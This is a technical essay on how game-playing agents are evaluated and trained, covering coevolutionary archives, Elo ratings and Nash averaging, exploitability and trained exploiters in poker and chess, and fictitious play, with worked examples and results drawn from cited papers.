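The hall of fame is the simplest method that keeps old opponents, and it is still in use. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that permanently keeps all past champions as opponents, partly to guard against cycling. Fictitious play, double oracle and league training also rely on keeping old opponents.

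The other three have a guarantee of monotonic progress. Yo and de Jong explain that the archive's approximation to its solution concept never gets worse if the search keeps supplying sufficiently varied new individuals. But nobody has a bound on how quickly it improves, so reaching a good approximation could take infeasibly long. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen concept. A Nash memory could improve forever without producing a single agent that plays well, because its answer may be a mixture of several agents.

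It might seem that an algorithm that remembered everything would be bound to improve. Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, proved that this depends on the solution concept. Even with perfect memory, the conventional choice of the highest scorer does not guarantee steady improvement, whereas the Nash equilibrium does. The three candidates above show how this can happen. Suppose the algorithm already has all three and discovers the tests in the order 1, 3, 2:

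| Known tests | Highest average | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.90) | A (0.90) |
| 1, 3 | C (0.60) | half A, half C (0.55) |
| 1, 3, 2 | A (0.63) | half A, half C (0.55) |

A has the highest average first, then C, then A again, even though the algorithm has forgotten nothing. This is consistent with MaxSolve's guarantee for the same concept if progress means a higher total on the known tests, because the best total rises from 0.9 to 1.2 to 1.9.

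In the equilibrium column, the solution improves even though its value falls from 0.90 to 0.55. A seemed to guarantee 0.90 only because the algorithm had not yet found test 3, on which A wins just 10% of the time. An agent's score can therefore fall during training because its opponents have got harder, even if the agent has not got worse.

### Past opponents and all opponents

Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, blamed much of the confusion about coevolution on researchers lumping together three kinds of progress: doing better against current opponents (local), previous opponents (historical), and all possible opponents (global). An agent's training score measures at most local progress. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), which evolves the instructions given to language-model agents, makes the same point about scores against current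 rivals and tracks progress with a separate reference measure.

Global progress is usually impossible to measure exactly, because nobody can play every opponent. Yo and de Jong could measure it because they chose a problem with only 512 possible tests. The candidates were rules for deciding whether most cells in a row of nine were on or off. Coevolution used 64 tests at a time, and the researchers compared each rule's score on those tests with its score on all 512. In individual runs, the correlation between the two scores was sometimes negative, so for some generations the algorithm tended to select worse rules. Coevolution still found better rules than an algorithm that used all 512 tests every time, given the same total number of evaluations. Occasional misleading scores may therefore be acceptable if they allow each rule to be evaluated on fewer tests.

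With robots, researchers have to rely on samples of opponents. Nolfi and Floreano repeated their experiment with a hall of fame, drawing ten opponents at random from all previous generations. This time, performance against the champions of all generations rose steadily. These robots also did somewhat better than those from plain coevolution when the two groups competed.

Then the researchers gave the prey a camera too. Robots evolved with the hall of fame again improved more steadily against the champions of their own run, but robots from plain coevolution now tended to beat them. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers attribute it to the growing archive, which weakens the selection pressure from current opponents. By generation 100, only about one in ten opponents came from the last ten generations. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing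 co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, cite this experiment as a warning against inferring from victories over ancestors that an agent is better overall.

In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved robots against some opponents and held the others back for testing. Each population had 80 robots. Ten agents evolved against ten opponents for 100 generations, and then the algorithm tested them against all 80 opponents and kept the 80 best agents, old or new. Changes that helped against the ten but hurt against the other seventy tended to disappear. In a control condition, all the agents evolved against all the opponents.

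Each version ran five times for 150,000 generations. A predator's score was the share of the time limit left when it caught the prey. With held-back opponents, the final predators showed historical progress, scoring about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 and about 0.25 against prey of their own generation. The test for global progress matched earlier robots with opponents from the final generation, which those robots had never met. Predators improved measurably on this test until about generation 80,000, and prey until about 120,000. The control condition showed no historical progress and almost no sign of global progress.

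Opponents from the future of the same run descend from opponents the agents met, so they are not a fully independent sample. Opponents from separate runs make a better test, and in that test too the robots from the main version beat those from the control. But progress may have continued after it became too small to detect with only five runs.

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, made a larger comparison, with ten runs for each of four methods. They took the best predator from each run and tested it against the best prey from all 40 runs:

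| Training method | Average predator score |
|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 |
| Modified MaxSolve | 0.34 |
| Hall of fame shared by ten populations | 0.42 |
| Held-back opponents | 0.57 |

The method with held-back opponents also ranked first for the prey. Part of its advantage may come from variety, since it kept 80 parents for each species while the ordinary hall of fame kept only one. Sharing a hall of fame among ten populations also raised the score, which suggests that variety helps.

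Even the best method left gaps. One predator trained with held-back opponents was effective against most prey, but spun harmlessly on the spot when it met one that moved back and forth. This looks more like a rule of thumb triggered by an unfamiliar cue than an aim limited to beating its training opponents, because spinning in place is a poor way to catch anything. Alternatively, the predator may have been trying to catch the prey but lacked the skill, since its network had only 25 internal units for working out what the prey was doing.

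## What do Elo ratings and Nash averaging measure?

The robot experiments compared agents by their average scores against a chosen set of opponents. Researchers who train game-playing programs more often report an Elo rating, a single number per player that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

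Elo predicts an expected score of 50% for a player whose rating equals the opponent's, 76% for a player with a 200-point lead, and 91% for a player with a 400-point lead. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating doesn't change them.

After each game, the player's rating changes by

$$K\,(S - \hat p_{ij})$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is a fixed step size, often 16 or 32. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. With $K = 32$, a player who is 200 points ahead gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. If this player really does win 76% of the time, the gains and losses cancel and the rating stays where it is.

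*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that when everyone plays everyone equally often, Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total of wins equals their actual total. Because only the totals have to match, very different tables of results can produce the same ratings.

### When one number per player is enough

The Elo formula looks simpler in terms of odds. Taking the logarithm of the odds that $i$ beats $j$ gives the difference $r_i - r_j$ times a constant. Going around any three players, the differences cancel, since $(r_i - r_j) + (r_j - r_k) + (r_k - r_i) = 0$. Let $L_{ij}$ be the true log-odds that $i$ beats $j$, which is $\log\big(p_{ij}/(1 - p_{ij})\big)$ if the true probability is $p_{ij}$. If Elo's predictions are right, then any three players satisfy

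$$L_{ij} + L_{jk} + L_{ki} = 0$$

Balduzzi and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the sum is zero for every triple, some set of ratings reproduces all the win probabilities exactly. Under this condition, if A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C.

Rock, paper and scissors fail this test completely. Each move beats one of the others and loses to one, so all three get the same rating, and Elo gives each side a 50% chance in matchups whose results are certain.

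Elo can also mispredict results in a game without any cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The ranking is clearly A, B, C, but under Elo the first two win rates imply that A beats C only 57% of the time. If the pool contains ten copies of B, the many close games against B dominate the ratings, and Elo predicts that A beats C about 63% of the time.

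### A cycle among Go programs

Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to published results for seven variants of AlphaGo and an older Go program called Zen. Two of the variants formed a cycle with Zen. One variant relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Matchup | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
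|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy variant against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value variant | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three matchups. No single rating per agent could have predicted all three correctly, because each agent is the favourite against one of the other two and the underdog against the other.

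The last column comes from multidimensional Elo, which gives each player a rating $r_i$ and two further numbers, $c_{i1}$ and $c_{i2}$. It predicts the log-odds of a win as

$$r_i - r_j + (c_{i1}c_{j2} - c_{i2}c_{j1})$$

with the ratings rescaled to remove the constant. The part in brackets is the formula for the disc game, so each player has a skill level and a position on a disc. Adding more pairs of numbers allows for more complicated cycles.

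The better fit is unsurprising, since the model uses 24 numbers to fit 28 matchups and Elo uses eight. A harder test is to predict future games. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, ran this test on eight sets of real results, including chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and votes between language models. A statistical test rejected Elo's model in all eight. Yet in seven of them, the best predictor of the next game was either Elo or a similar method that also gives each player a single skill level. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, where the "players" were 27 types of deck with thousands of games each.

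Tang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data. The average StarCraft player in their dataset had played only 39 games, which is too few to estimate several numbers per player well. A researcher with a population of trained agents can usually run as many games between them as the budget allows, so the richer models are more useful for those agents than for players on a public ladder.

### Copies in the pool

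Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. The log-odds of a 99% favourite are about 4.6. By symmetry, the three agents have equal ratings. Now add a second copy of C:

| | A | B | C | Copy of C | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | +1.15 | 0 |
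| **C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Copy of C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By plain average, B now ranks best and A worst, though neither has changed how it plays. Elo ratings shift in the same direction. If the favourite in each pairing wins only 90% of the time, adding a copy of C raises B's Elo rating by more than 60 points and lowers A's by as much.

The choice of who plays whom can distort ratings even more. Hamilton and colleagues prove their result about Elo and cycles using schedules in which the matchups form a chain. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C would beat A, each 99% of the time, but A and C never play each other. The ratings then have to fit only the other two matchups, which puts A about 800 points above B and 1,600 above C. Elo therefore predicts that A would almost never lose to C.

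This matters for population-based training, which repeatedly copies agents. Suppose the training algorithm used ratings to decide which agents to copy. Many copies of C would raise B's rating, so the algorithm would copy B. Many copies of B would then raise A's rating. The population would move around the cycle, and at each stage the agent being copied would appear to be the best.

### Nash averaging

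Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. It works as follows:

1. Convert every win rate to log-odds, as in the table.
2. Imagine a game in which two people each pick an agent from the pool to play for them, and may pick at random. Find the Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average.
3. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

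With the original three agents, the equilibrium is one third each. After the copying, C and its copy share a third between them. Any split of that third is an equilibrium, so the method picks the most even one, called the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The weights are then 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B, and 1/6 each for C and its copy. A's score is

$$\tfrac13(4.6) + \tfrac16(-4.6) + \tfrac16(-4.6) = 0$$

and the other scores are also zero. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that adding copies never changes the scores. In a transitive pool, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the best agent or agents, so the method measures how well everyone does against the best, and a thousand extra beginners make no difference.

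The scores can be unstable, however. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has a tiny edge over A, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If A has the tiny edge, A is unbeaten, so it takes all the weight, and B's score drops to −1.5. A few lucky games between A and C can therefore decide whether B is rated as A's equal or as losing to A about four times in five.

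Nash averaging also doesn't help with opponents outside the pool, because they have no weight in the equilibrium, just as they have none in the training objective.

### Objections, and voting as an alternative

The same method can score agents on a set of tasks, with one side picking the agent and the other picking the task on which it does worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied for first. They concluded that the better-than-human averages in earlier work came from a set of games that happened to suit the programs.

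Lanctot and colleagues object that such a result may rest on very little evidence. When they ran Nash averaging on eight Atari agents, the equilibrium used only four of the 54 games. When they added a human and an agent that moves at random, it again used four, but only Breakout was in both sets. Because Nash averaging ignores copies, an evaluator who thinks one task matters twice as much as another can't express this by counting it twice. If tasks are scored on different scales, the evaluator also has to convert the scores to a common scale first. On the raw Atari scores, the equilibrium would put all its weight on a skiing game with huge negative scores.

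Lanctot and colleagues suggest evaluating agents with social choice theory, the study of voting. Each task acts as a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The tasks' scores don't need a common scale, and the evaluator can give some tasks more votes. On the Atari data, all nine voting rules they tried ranked Rainbow first. The order of the original eight agents hardly changed when the human and the random player were added.

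On about 31,000 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, some voting rules also predicted the order of finish in new games better than Elo did, although one common rule did worse.

Marris, Liu and colleagues point out in *Deviation Ratings* (2025) that rankings discard the margin of victory, so a narrow win counts the same as a crushing one. The voting rules also give different results when there is no clear winner. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which finds the Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the vote margins. This is close to Nash averaging, except that the evaluator controls how much each task counts.

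The choice between these methods matters less than it seems for judging what an agent is pursuing. Each method averages results against known opponents in a different way, and none adds information about unknown opponents.

### What "superhuman" means for a rated agent

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players move armies around a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the area near their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent by pure self-play against its current version, with a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. They then had a fixed copy play on the game's public ladder for two months.

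The agent came first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. To check the official ratings, Straka and colleagues recalculated Elo for all 14,616 players from the 173,776 ranked games of the period. The agent was again first, but how certain its lead was depended on $K$. A larger $K$ makes a rating follow recent games more closely. They estimated the uncertainty by redrawing whole days of games at random:

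| $K$ | Games a rating roughly reflects | Agent's lead in points | Chance that another player rates at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 154 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 137 | 6% |
| 40 | 10 | 156 | 25% |

The figure at $K = 40$ is large partly because there are thousands of players and each rating reflects only about ten games, so at least one player is likely to be on a lucky streak.

A player can also rank first without beating the strongest rival, by beating everyone else more reliably. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates agents against fixed pools of human-made entries in 12 games, and it cautions that a gold medal, meaning first place, doesn't establish that an agent beat the human leader head-to-head or played optimally.

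Straka and colleagues' best evidence is their head-to-head results. The agent beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. The first player had 256 games to find a weakness and still lost about three quarters of them.

The claim that the agent is superhuman is therefore well supported if "superhuman" means stronger than the people who played on this ladder. The ratings don't show that it plays perfectly or that nobody could design an opponent to beat it, which only a worst-case test could establish. Humans won 18% of their games, and the ratings don't show whether they exploited real weaknesses or guessed hidden information correctly by luck.

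As with the Capture the Flag agents, success against humans doesn't show whether the agent is trying to win or has many habits that happen to work against people too.

### What a rising rating says about an agent's aim

Choosing agents by their Elo ratings can favour improvement in only a few skills. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who repeatedly release the model with the highest Elo rating, based on user prompts that test several separate skills. The models specialised in the skills that the prompts tested most often. If 70% of prompts test coding and 30% test writing, a small improvement in coding raises the average score more than twice as much as the same improvement in writing, so coding improves first every time. When the developers used equilibrium ratings instead, the models kept a wider range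 of skills.

Opponents can serve as prompts. If most of a pool attacks early, the quickest way for an agent to raise its rating is to learn to punish early attacks, even if it then loses to the few patient players. An agent could gain points this way whether it wants to win, is only fitting its play to this pool, or has learned some other useful rule of thumb. A rating can also rise without any change in the agent, as B's did when someone copied C.

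If the pool of opponents and the schedule stay fixed, a rising rating means that the agent is beating those opponents more often. The rise isn't evidence of what the agent would do against a player from outside the pool.

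## What does exploitability measure, and what does it miss?

Exploitability measures an agent's worst result against any possible opponent, so unlike a rating, it does not depend on which opponents the evaluator included. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* uses it because an agent can score well against fixed opponents by exploiting their quirks, yet lose badly to a different opponent.

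### The definition

Let $\phi(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average result of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and let $v^*$ be the value of the game, which is the result that perfect play guarantees. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_\sigma \phi(\pi, \sigma)$$

An opponent that achieves the minimum is a best response to $\pi$. If the game gives neither player an advantage, $v^*$ is 0 and exploitability is the average loss to a best response. In rock-paper-scissors:

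| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Half rock, a quarter each paper and scissors | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |

Only these three opponents need checking, since the result against any mixture of moves is an average of the three.

In poker one player acts first, so the two seats differ, and researchers usually measure a pair of policies, one for each seat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the formula

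$$\text{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_1'} u(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} u(\pi_1, \pi_2')\Big]$$

where $u$ is the average payoff to the first player. The first term is the most that anyone could win from $\pi_2$, and the second is the worst result that anyone could inflict on $\pi_1$. The actual result, $u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, lies between them. If the two terms are equal, neither player can gain by changing policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The value $v^*$ has dropped out, so researchers can compute exploitability without first solving the game. Some papers leave out the ½, which doubles their figures.

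Schmid (2021) proves in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that in two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium policies are exactly those with the highest worst-case expected payoff. A player who follows them and takes each seat half the time can't lose on average to any opponent.

### Computing it exactly

Once the policy under test is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, so finding a best response to it is a single-agent problem. A program can solve this problem by working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the exploiter's decisions, the program picks the action with the best average result. At every other point, it averages over the cards that might be dealt or the actions the tested policy might take.

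Because the opponent's cards are hidden, the exploiter has to choose one action for all the hands its opponent might hold. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and bets with every strong hand and a tenth of the weak ones. After a bet, the chance of a strong hand is 1/1.1, or about 91%, so the exploiter gives its results against strong hands 91% of the weight when it compares actions.

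This works well for small games. Leduc poker, a standard test game with a small deck, has 288 distinguishable decision situations, and a best response takes about 30 microseconds to compute. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exploitability exactly in under two minutes for five games with millions of such situations, and used them to compare training methods over 7,000 runs. The calculation is barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has about $10^{160}$.

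### A lower bound for poker programs

In a game that large, researchers build an exploiter and see how much it wins. The true best response wins at least as much, so the exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap exploiter called local best response. It has access to the tested program's policy and works as follows:

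1. It starts by treating all the private hands its opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, it updates these probabilities, as in the example of the strong and weak hands.
3. For each action it could take, it estimates its winnings on the assumption that nobody will bet again, though the opponent may fold immediately after a bet.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

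For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the exploiter considers betting 10 more. The opponent's policy folds to this bet 60% of the time, and the exploiter would beat 30% of the hands that stay in. The estimate is

$$0.6(10) + 0.4\,[0.3(20) - 0.7(10)] = 5.6$$

If checking would win the pot 45% of the time, it is worth 4.5, so the exploiter bluffs.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

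| Program | Highest loss found |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |

Even allowing for chance, every program could lose at least 3,180, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand. The programs were therefore very far from equilibrium, even though they were good at beating each other. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margins between the top three in their matches were less than 24.

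The bound depends heavily on the exploiter. Local best response won only 763 from Slumbot when it could choose among 56 actions from the first round, but 3,763 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet. Local best response is greedy, and its early bets made Slumbot fold hands on which Slumbot would have lost more later.

In another case, a program used only a few bet sizes. An exact best response limited to those sizes could win 90 against it, but local best response lost 536. An exploiter's loss gives no useful lower bound on exploitability, which can never be below zero.

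### Poker since then

The programs that Lisý and Bowling tested solved a smaller version of the game in advance, treating similar hands as identical. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) built DeepStack, which instead computes a new strategy at each decision, using a neural network to estimate what will happen later in the hand. DeepStack beat 33 professionals by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands. Local best response lost more than 350 per hand to it, in the same units, under every setting they tried. They concluded that either DeepStack was much less exploitable than the older programs or finding its weaknesses would take a better search.

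Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a hold'em agent by self-play in four days, with little poker-specific knowledge. Across 900,000 hands it was level with the latest version of Slumbot, and local best response lost heavily to it, but its exploitability remains unknown. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of games for testing learning algorithms, reports exploitability for two small poker games but evaluates agents for full hold'em by their results against a reference agent.

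### Training an opponent

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, replaced them with a learning exploiter that works for most two-player zero-sum games. Their method, approximate best response, freezes the tested agent and trains an opponent against it with reinforcement learning and search, much as AlphaZero learns. They compared it with local best response on three very simple policies in a simplified hold'em, where they knew the exact answers:

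| Policy tested | Share found by local best response | Share found by approximate best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always call | 99.1% | 69% |
| Random actions | 64.6% | 98.9% |

Local best response does well against an opponent that always calls because it assumes every opponent will play in nearly that way. Fully exploiting random play requires planning several steps ahead, which local best response can't do.

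Trained exploiters are now common in games too big for exact computation. *NashPG (2025)*, for example, describes training a new one at each checkpoint. Exploiters can reveal large weaknesses in agents that look strong. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for competitive Pokémon battles that won matches against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. After three million steps of training, an exploiter beat the same agent about 100% of the time. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks (2026)*, card-game agents that were closely matched head to head scored 28 points apart against a best-response learner, though this result comes from only one exploiter run per agent.

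When a trained exploiter fails, the result is hard to interpret. Timbers and colleagues trained their own AlphaZero-style chess program and tried to exploit copies saved at different stages. The exploiter beat the copy from 50,000 training steps but none from 100,000 steps onwards. Yet the finished program couldn't beat Stockfish above level 5, so it was far from perfect. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the exploiter won no games early in its training against the later copies, so it had no reward to learn from.

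### Strong players with the worst possible score

Timbers et al. and Schmid point out that two chess players can both be maximally exploitable even when one is obviously better. For example, one player may be superb except for one obscure line of play that always beats them, while the other resigns on the first move of every game.

The same problem arises for any policy that always makes the same move in the same position, in a game that has no chance or hidden information and always ends in a win or a loss. An opponent that can beat this policy once can beat it every time by repeating the same moves. So from a position that perfect play would win, the policy's exploitability is either zero or the maximum. A policy that chose equally often between two openings, only one of which an opponent can beat, would lose half its games to the best response instead of all of them. Poker and rock-paper-scissors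 give more graded scores because good play in those games already involves randomizing.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how much an agent wins against ordinary opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who mixes the three moves equally only breaks even on average, even against someone who almost always plays rock. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium policy against a badly trained agent, and the policy won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

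Winning more from weak players usually means taking a risk. Against the earlier opponent who plays rock 60% of the time, always playing paper earns 0.4 per game. Suppose a player commits to paper in a share $\lambda$ of games and mixes all three moves equally in the rest. The player earns an average of $0.4\lambda$ per game from this opponent, but would lose an average of $\lambda$ per game to someone who always plays scissors. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the player earns 0.1 per game and has an exploitability of 0.25.

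Poker researchers have begun to measure both sides of this tradeoff. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits (2026)* reports each agent's winnings from flawed opponents and the highest exploitability it reached. The agent in *AlphaExploitem (2026)* learned to take advantage of weak players, and in Leduc poker it came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy. But breaking even against such a policy doesn't show that an agent has low exploitability, because the policy isn't designed to exploit mistakes.

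### Counting the cost of the exploiter

The superb chess player and the one who resigns differ in how hard they are to beat. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how much training an exploiter needs. One way to write this is to restrict the minimum in the definition:

$$\text{expl}_B(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma_B} \phi(\pi, \sigma)$$

where $\Sigma_B$ is the set of opponents that a given search can find with budget $B$. The player who resigns has the maximum score even at a budget of zero. The superb player's score stays low until the budget is large enough to find the losing line.

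Researchers have used several such restrictions. *AlphaStar Unplugged (2023)* takes an agent's worst result against a fixed set of reference agents, which takes little compute but misses any weakness that none of those agents exploits. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration (2020)* gives the exploiter only a few samples of the policy. According to the paper, weak agents can still do well on this measure. For instance, copies of an agent could play moves fixed in advance and join forces against anyone who deviates.

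The score now depends on the search method as well as the agent. A method that happens to try the losing line early would make the superb chess player look weak. So agents can be meaningfully compared only if their exploiters use the same method and budget, preferably over several runs each.

### From distance to aims

Exploitability measures how far an agent is from perfect play, in points or chips. Using it as evidence of what the agent is pursuing requires a further argument, which is stronger for low scores than for high ones.

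The minimum in the definition covers every opponent outside the training pool, so an agent with low exploitability will hold its own against all of them. This supports the reading that it pursues winning in general, since an agent that had only learned to beat a narrow pool would probably lose to some of them. For example, "always paper" never loses to a pool of rock-players and paper-players, but it has the maximum exploitability of 1 because scissors always beats it.

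A player who chooses rock-paper-scissors moves by rolling a die can have an exploitability of zero. Rolling a die involves no aim, and the player won't switch to paper when the opponent keeps playing rock. In a more complicated game, a large enough set of good heuristics could also produce a low score. Low exploitability is strong evidence that an agent hasn't just fit narrowly to past opponents, but much weaker evidence that it isn't using a mix of heuristics.

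High exploitability could have several causes. The agent may want to win but lack the skill. It may be taking a sensible risk to win more from the weak players it expects to meet. The test is also unusually harsh, because the exploiter can practise millions of times against an agent that can't learn from its defeats.

The poker programs show why the cause matters. Lisý and Bowling traced much of the loss to grouping similar hands together. A program that can't tell two hands apart will misplay at least one of them, however well its choices serve the aim of winning chips. But the program with only a few bet sizes had a different weakness. When an opponent bet an unfamiliar amount, it replied as if the opponent had made the most similar familiar bet, and local best response won 2,403 from it. An observer could predict those mistakes by working out the right reply to the familiar bet, as the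 second reading suggests, although in this case the programmers had built the substitution in.

Testing the exploiter against other players also helps explain its wins. If it beats everyone, it may be a stronger player than the agent. If it loses to most of them, its wins must come from a weakness particular to that agent. Some programs that beat superhuman Go programs, for example, lose to amateurs. Games against such an exploiter will show what the agent does when its usual play stops working.

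## What does each way of choosing training opponents aim at?

A designer can try to remove an agent's weaknesses by changing which opponents it trains against. The main training schemes differ mostly in how heavily they weight each opponent in the pool.

| Scheme | Opponents of the newest agent | What success would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | Its latest copy | One agent that nobody beats |
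| Fictitious play | All earlier agents, equally often | An equilibrium mixture of all the agents |
| Double oracle and PSRO | The equilibrium mixture of the agents so far | An equilibrium mixture of fewer agents |
| Rectified Nash | Members of that mixture that it already beats or ties | A varied population of specialists |
| AlphaStar's league | Past and present rivals, especially those it loses to | A main agent that nobody in the league beats |
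| Regularised policy gradient | Its latest copy, with a pull towards random play | One agent at or near equilibrium |

If plain self-play settles on an agent $v$ that is a best response to itself, then $\phi(v', v) \le \phi(v, v) = 0$ for every other agent $v'$. No agent beats $v$, so its exploitability is zero. But such an agent may not exist, as in rock-paper-scissors if each agent can only play one fixed move. A network that outputs probabilities could represent playing all three moves with equal probability, but Rudolph and colleagues point out that plain gradient training generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically instead of reaching that strategy.

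### Fictitious play

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of the opponent's past moves. In self-play, this means training each new agent against a uniform sample of all its predecessors.

Suppose the first agent plays rock, and each later agent plays the best response to the average of the earlier ones. If two moves are equally good, the agent prefers rock to paper and paper to scissors. The totals and the exploitability of the average are those at the end of each run of rounds:

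| Rounds | New agents play | Total rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the newest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5–9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 10–16 | Rock | 8, 3, 5 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 17–25 | Paper | 8, 12, 5 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 26–36 | Scissors | 8, 12, 16 | 0.11 | 1 |

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the general pattern. Each run is two rounds longer than the last, and after $t = 9k^2$ rounds the best reply to the average earns $2/(9k) = 2/(3\sqrt{t})$. The average therefore slowly approaches equal mixing. Its exploitability takes about 4,400 rounds to fall to 0.01.

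The newest agent never improves. At any point it plays only one move, and an opponent who knows which one can win every game. After a million rounds, it plays the same move for about 2,000 rounds before switching, so an engineer who watched only the newest agent might conclude that training had settled.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that its exploitability always falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, as it does here. Wang disproved this with a ten-action game in which the rate is $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the first move. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) then built a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k \ge 2$, which proves that there is no slowest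 rate of this kind. In their game with 76 actions, $k$ is 8, so halving the exploitability takes $2^8 = 256$ times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in rock-paper-scissors.

Even the average may never settle on one policy. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, studied games in which a player has a range of equilibrium mixtures. In one example, the player has two actions and can safely use the first anywhere from 25% to 75% of the time. While the average is inside this range, the opponent's best response is a third option that pays the player the same whatever the player does. The player then has no reason to switch, and repeats one action until the average leaves the range. The average gets ever closer to the range as a whole but keeps moving back and forth across it.

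### Deploying one member of the mixture

To play the mixture, a program picks one of the past agents at random before each game and uses it until the game ends. This protects the program only because the opponent doesn't know which agent is playing. A company that shipped only the newest agent would lose that protection, since in rock-paper-scissors, for example, that agent might always play scissors.

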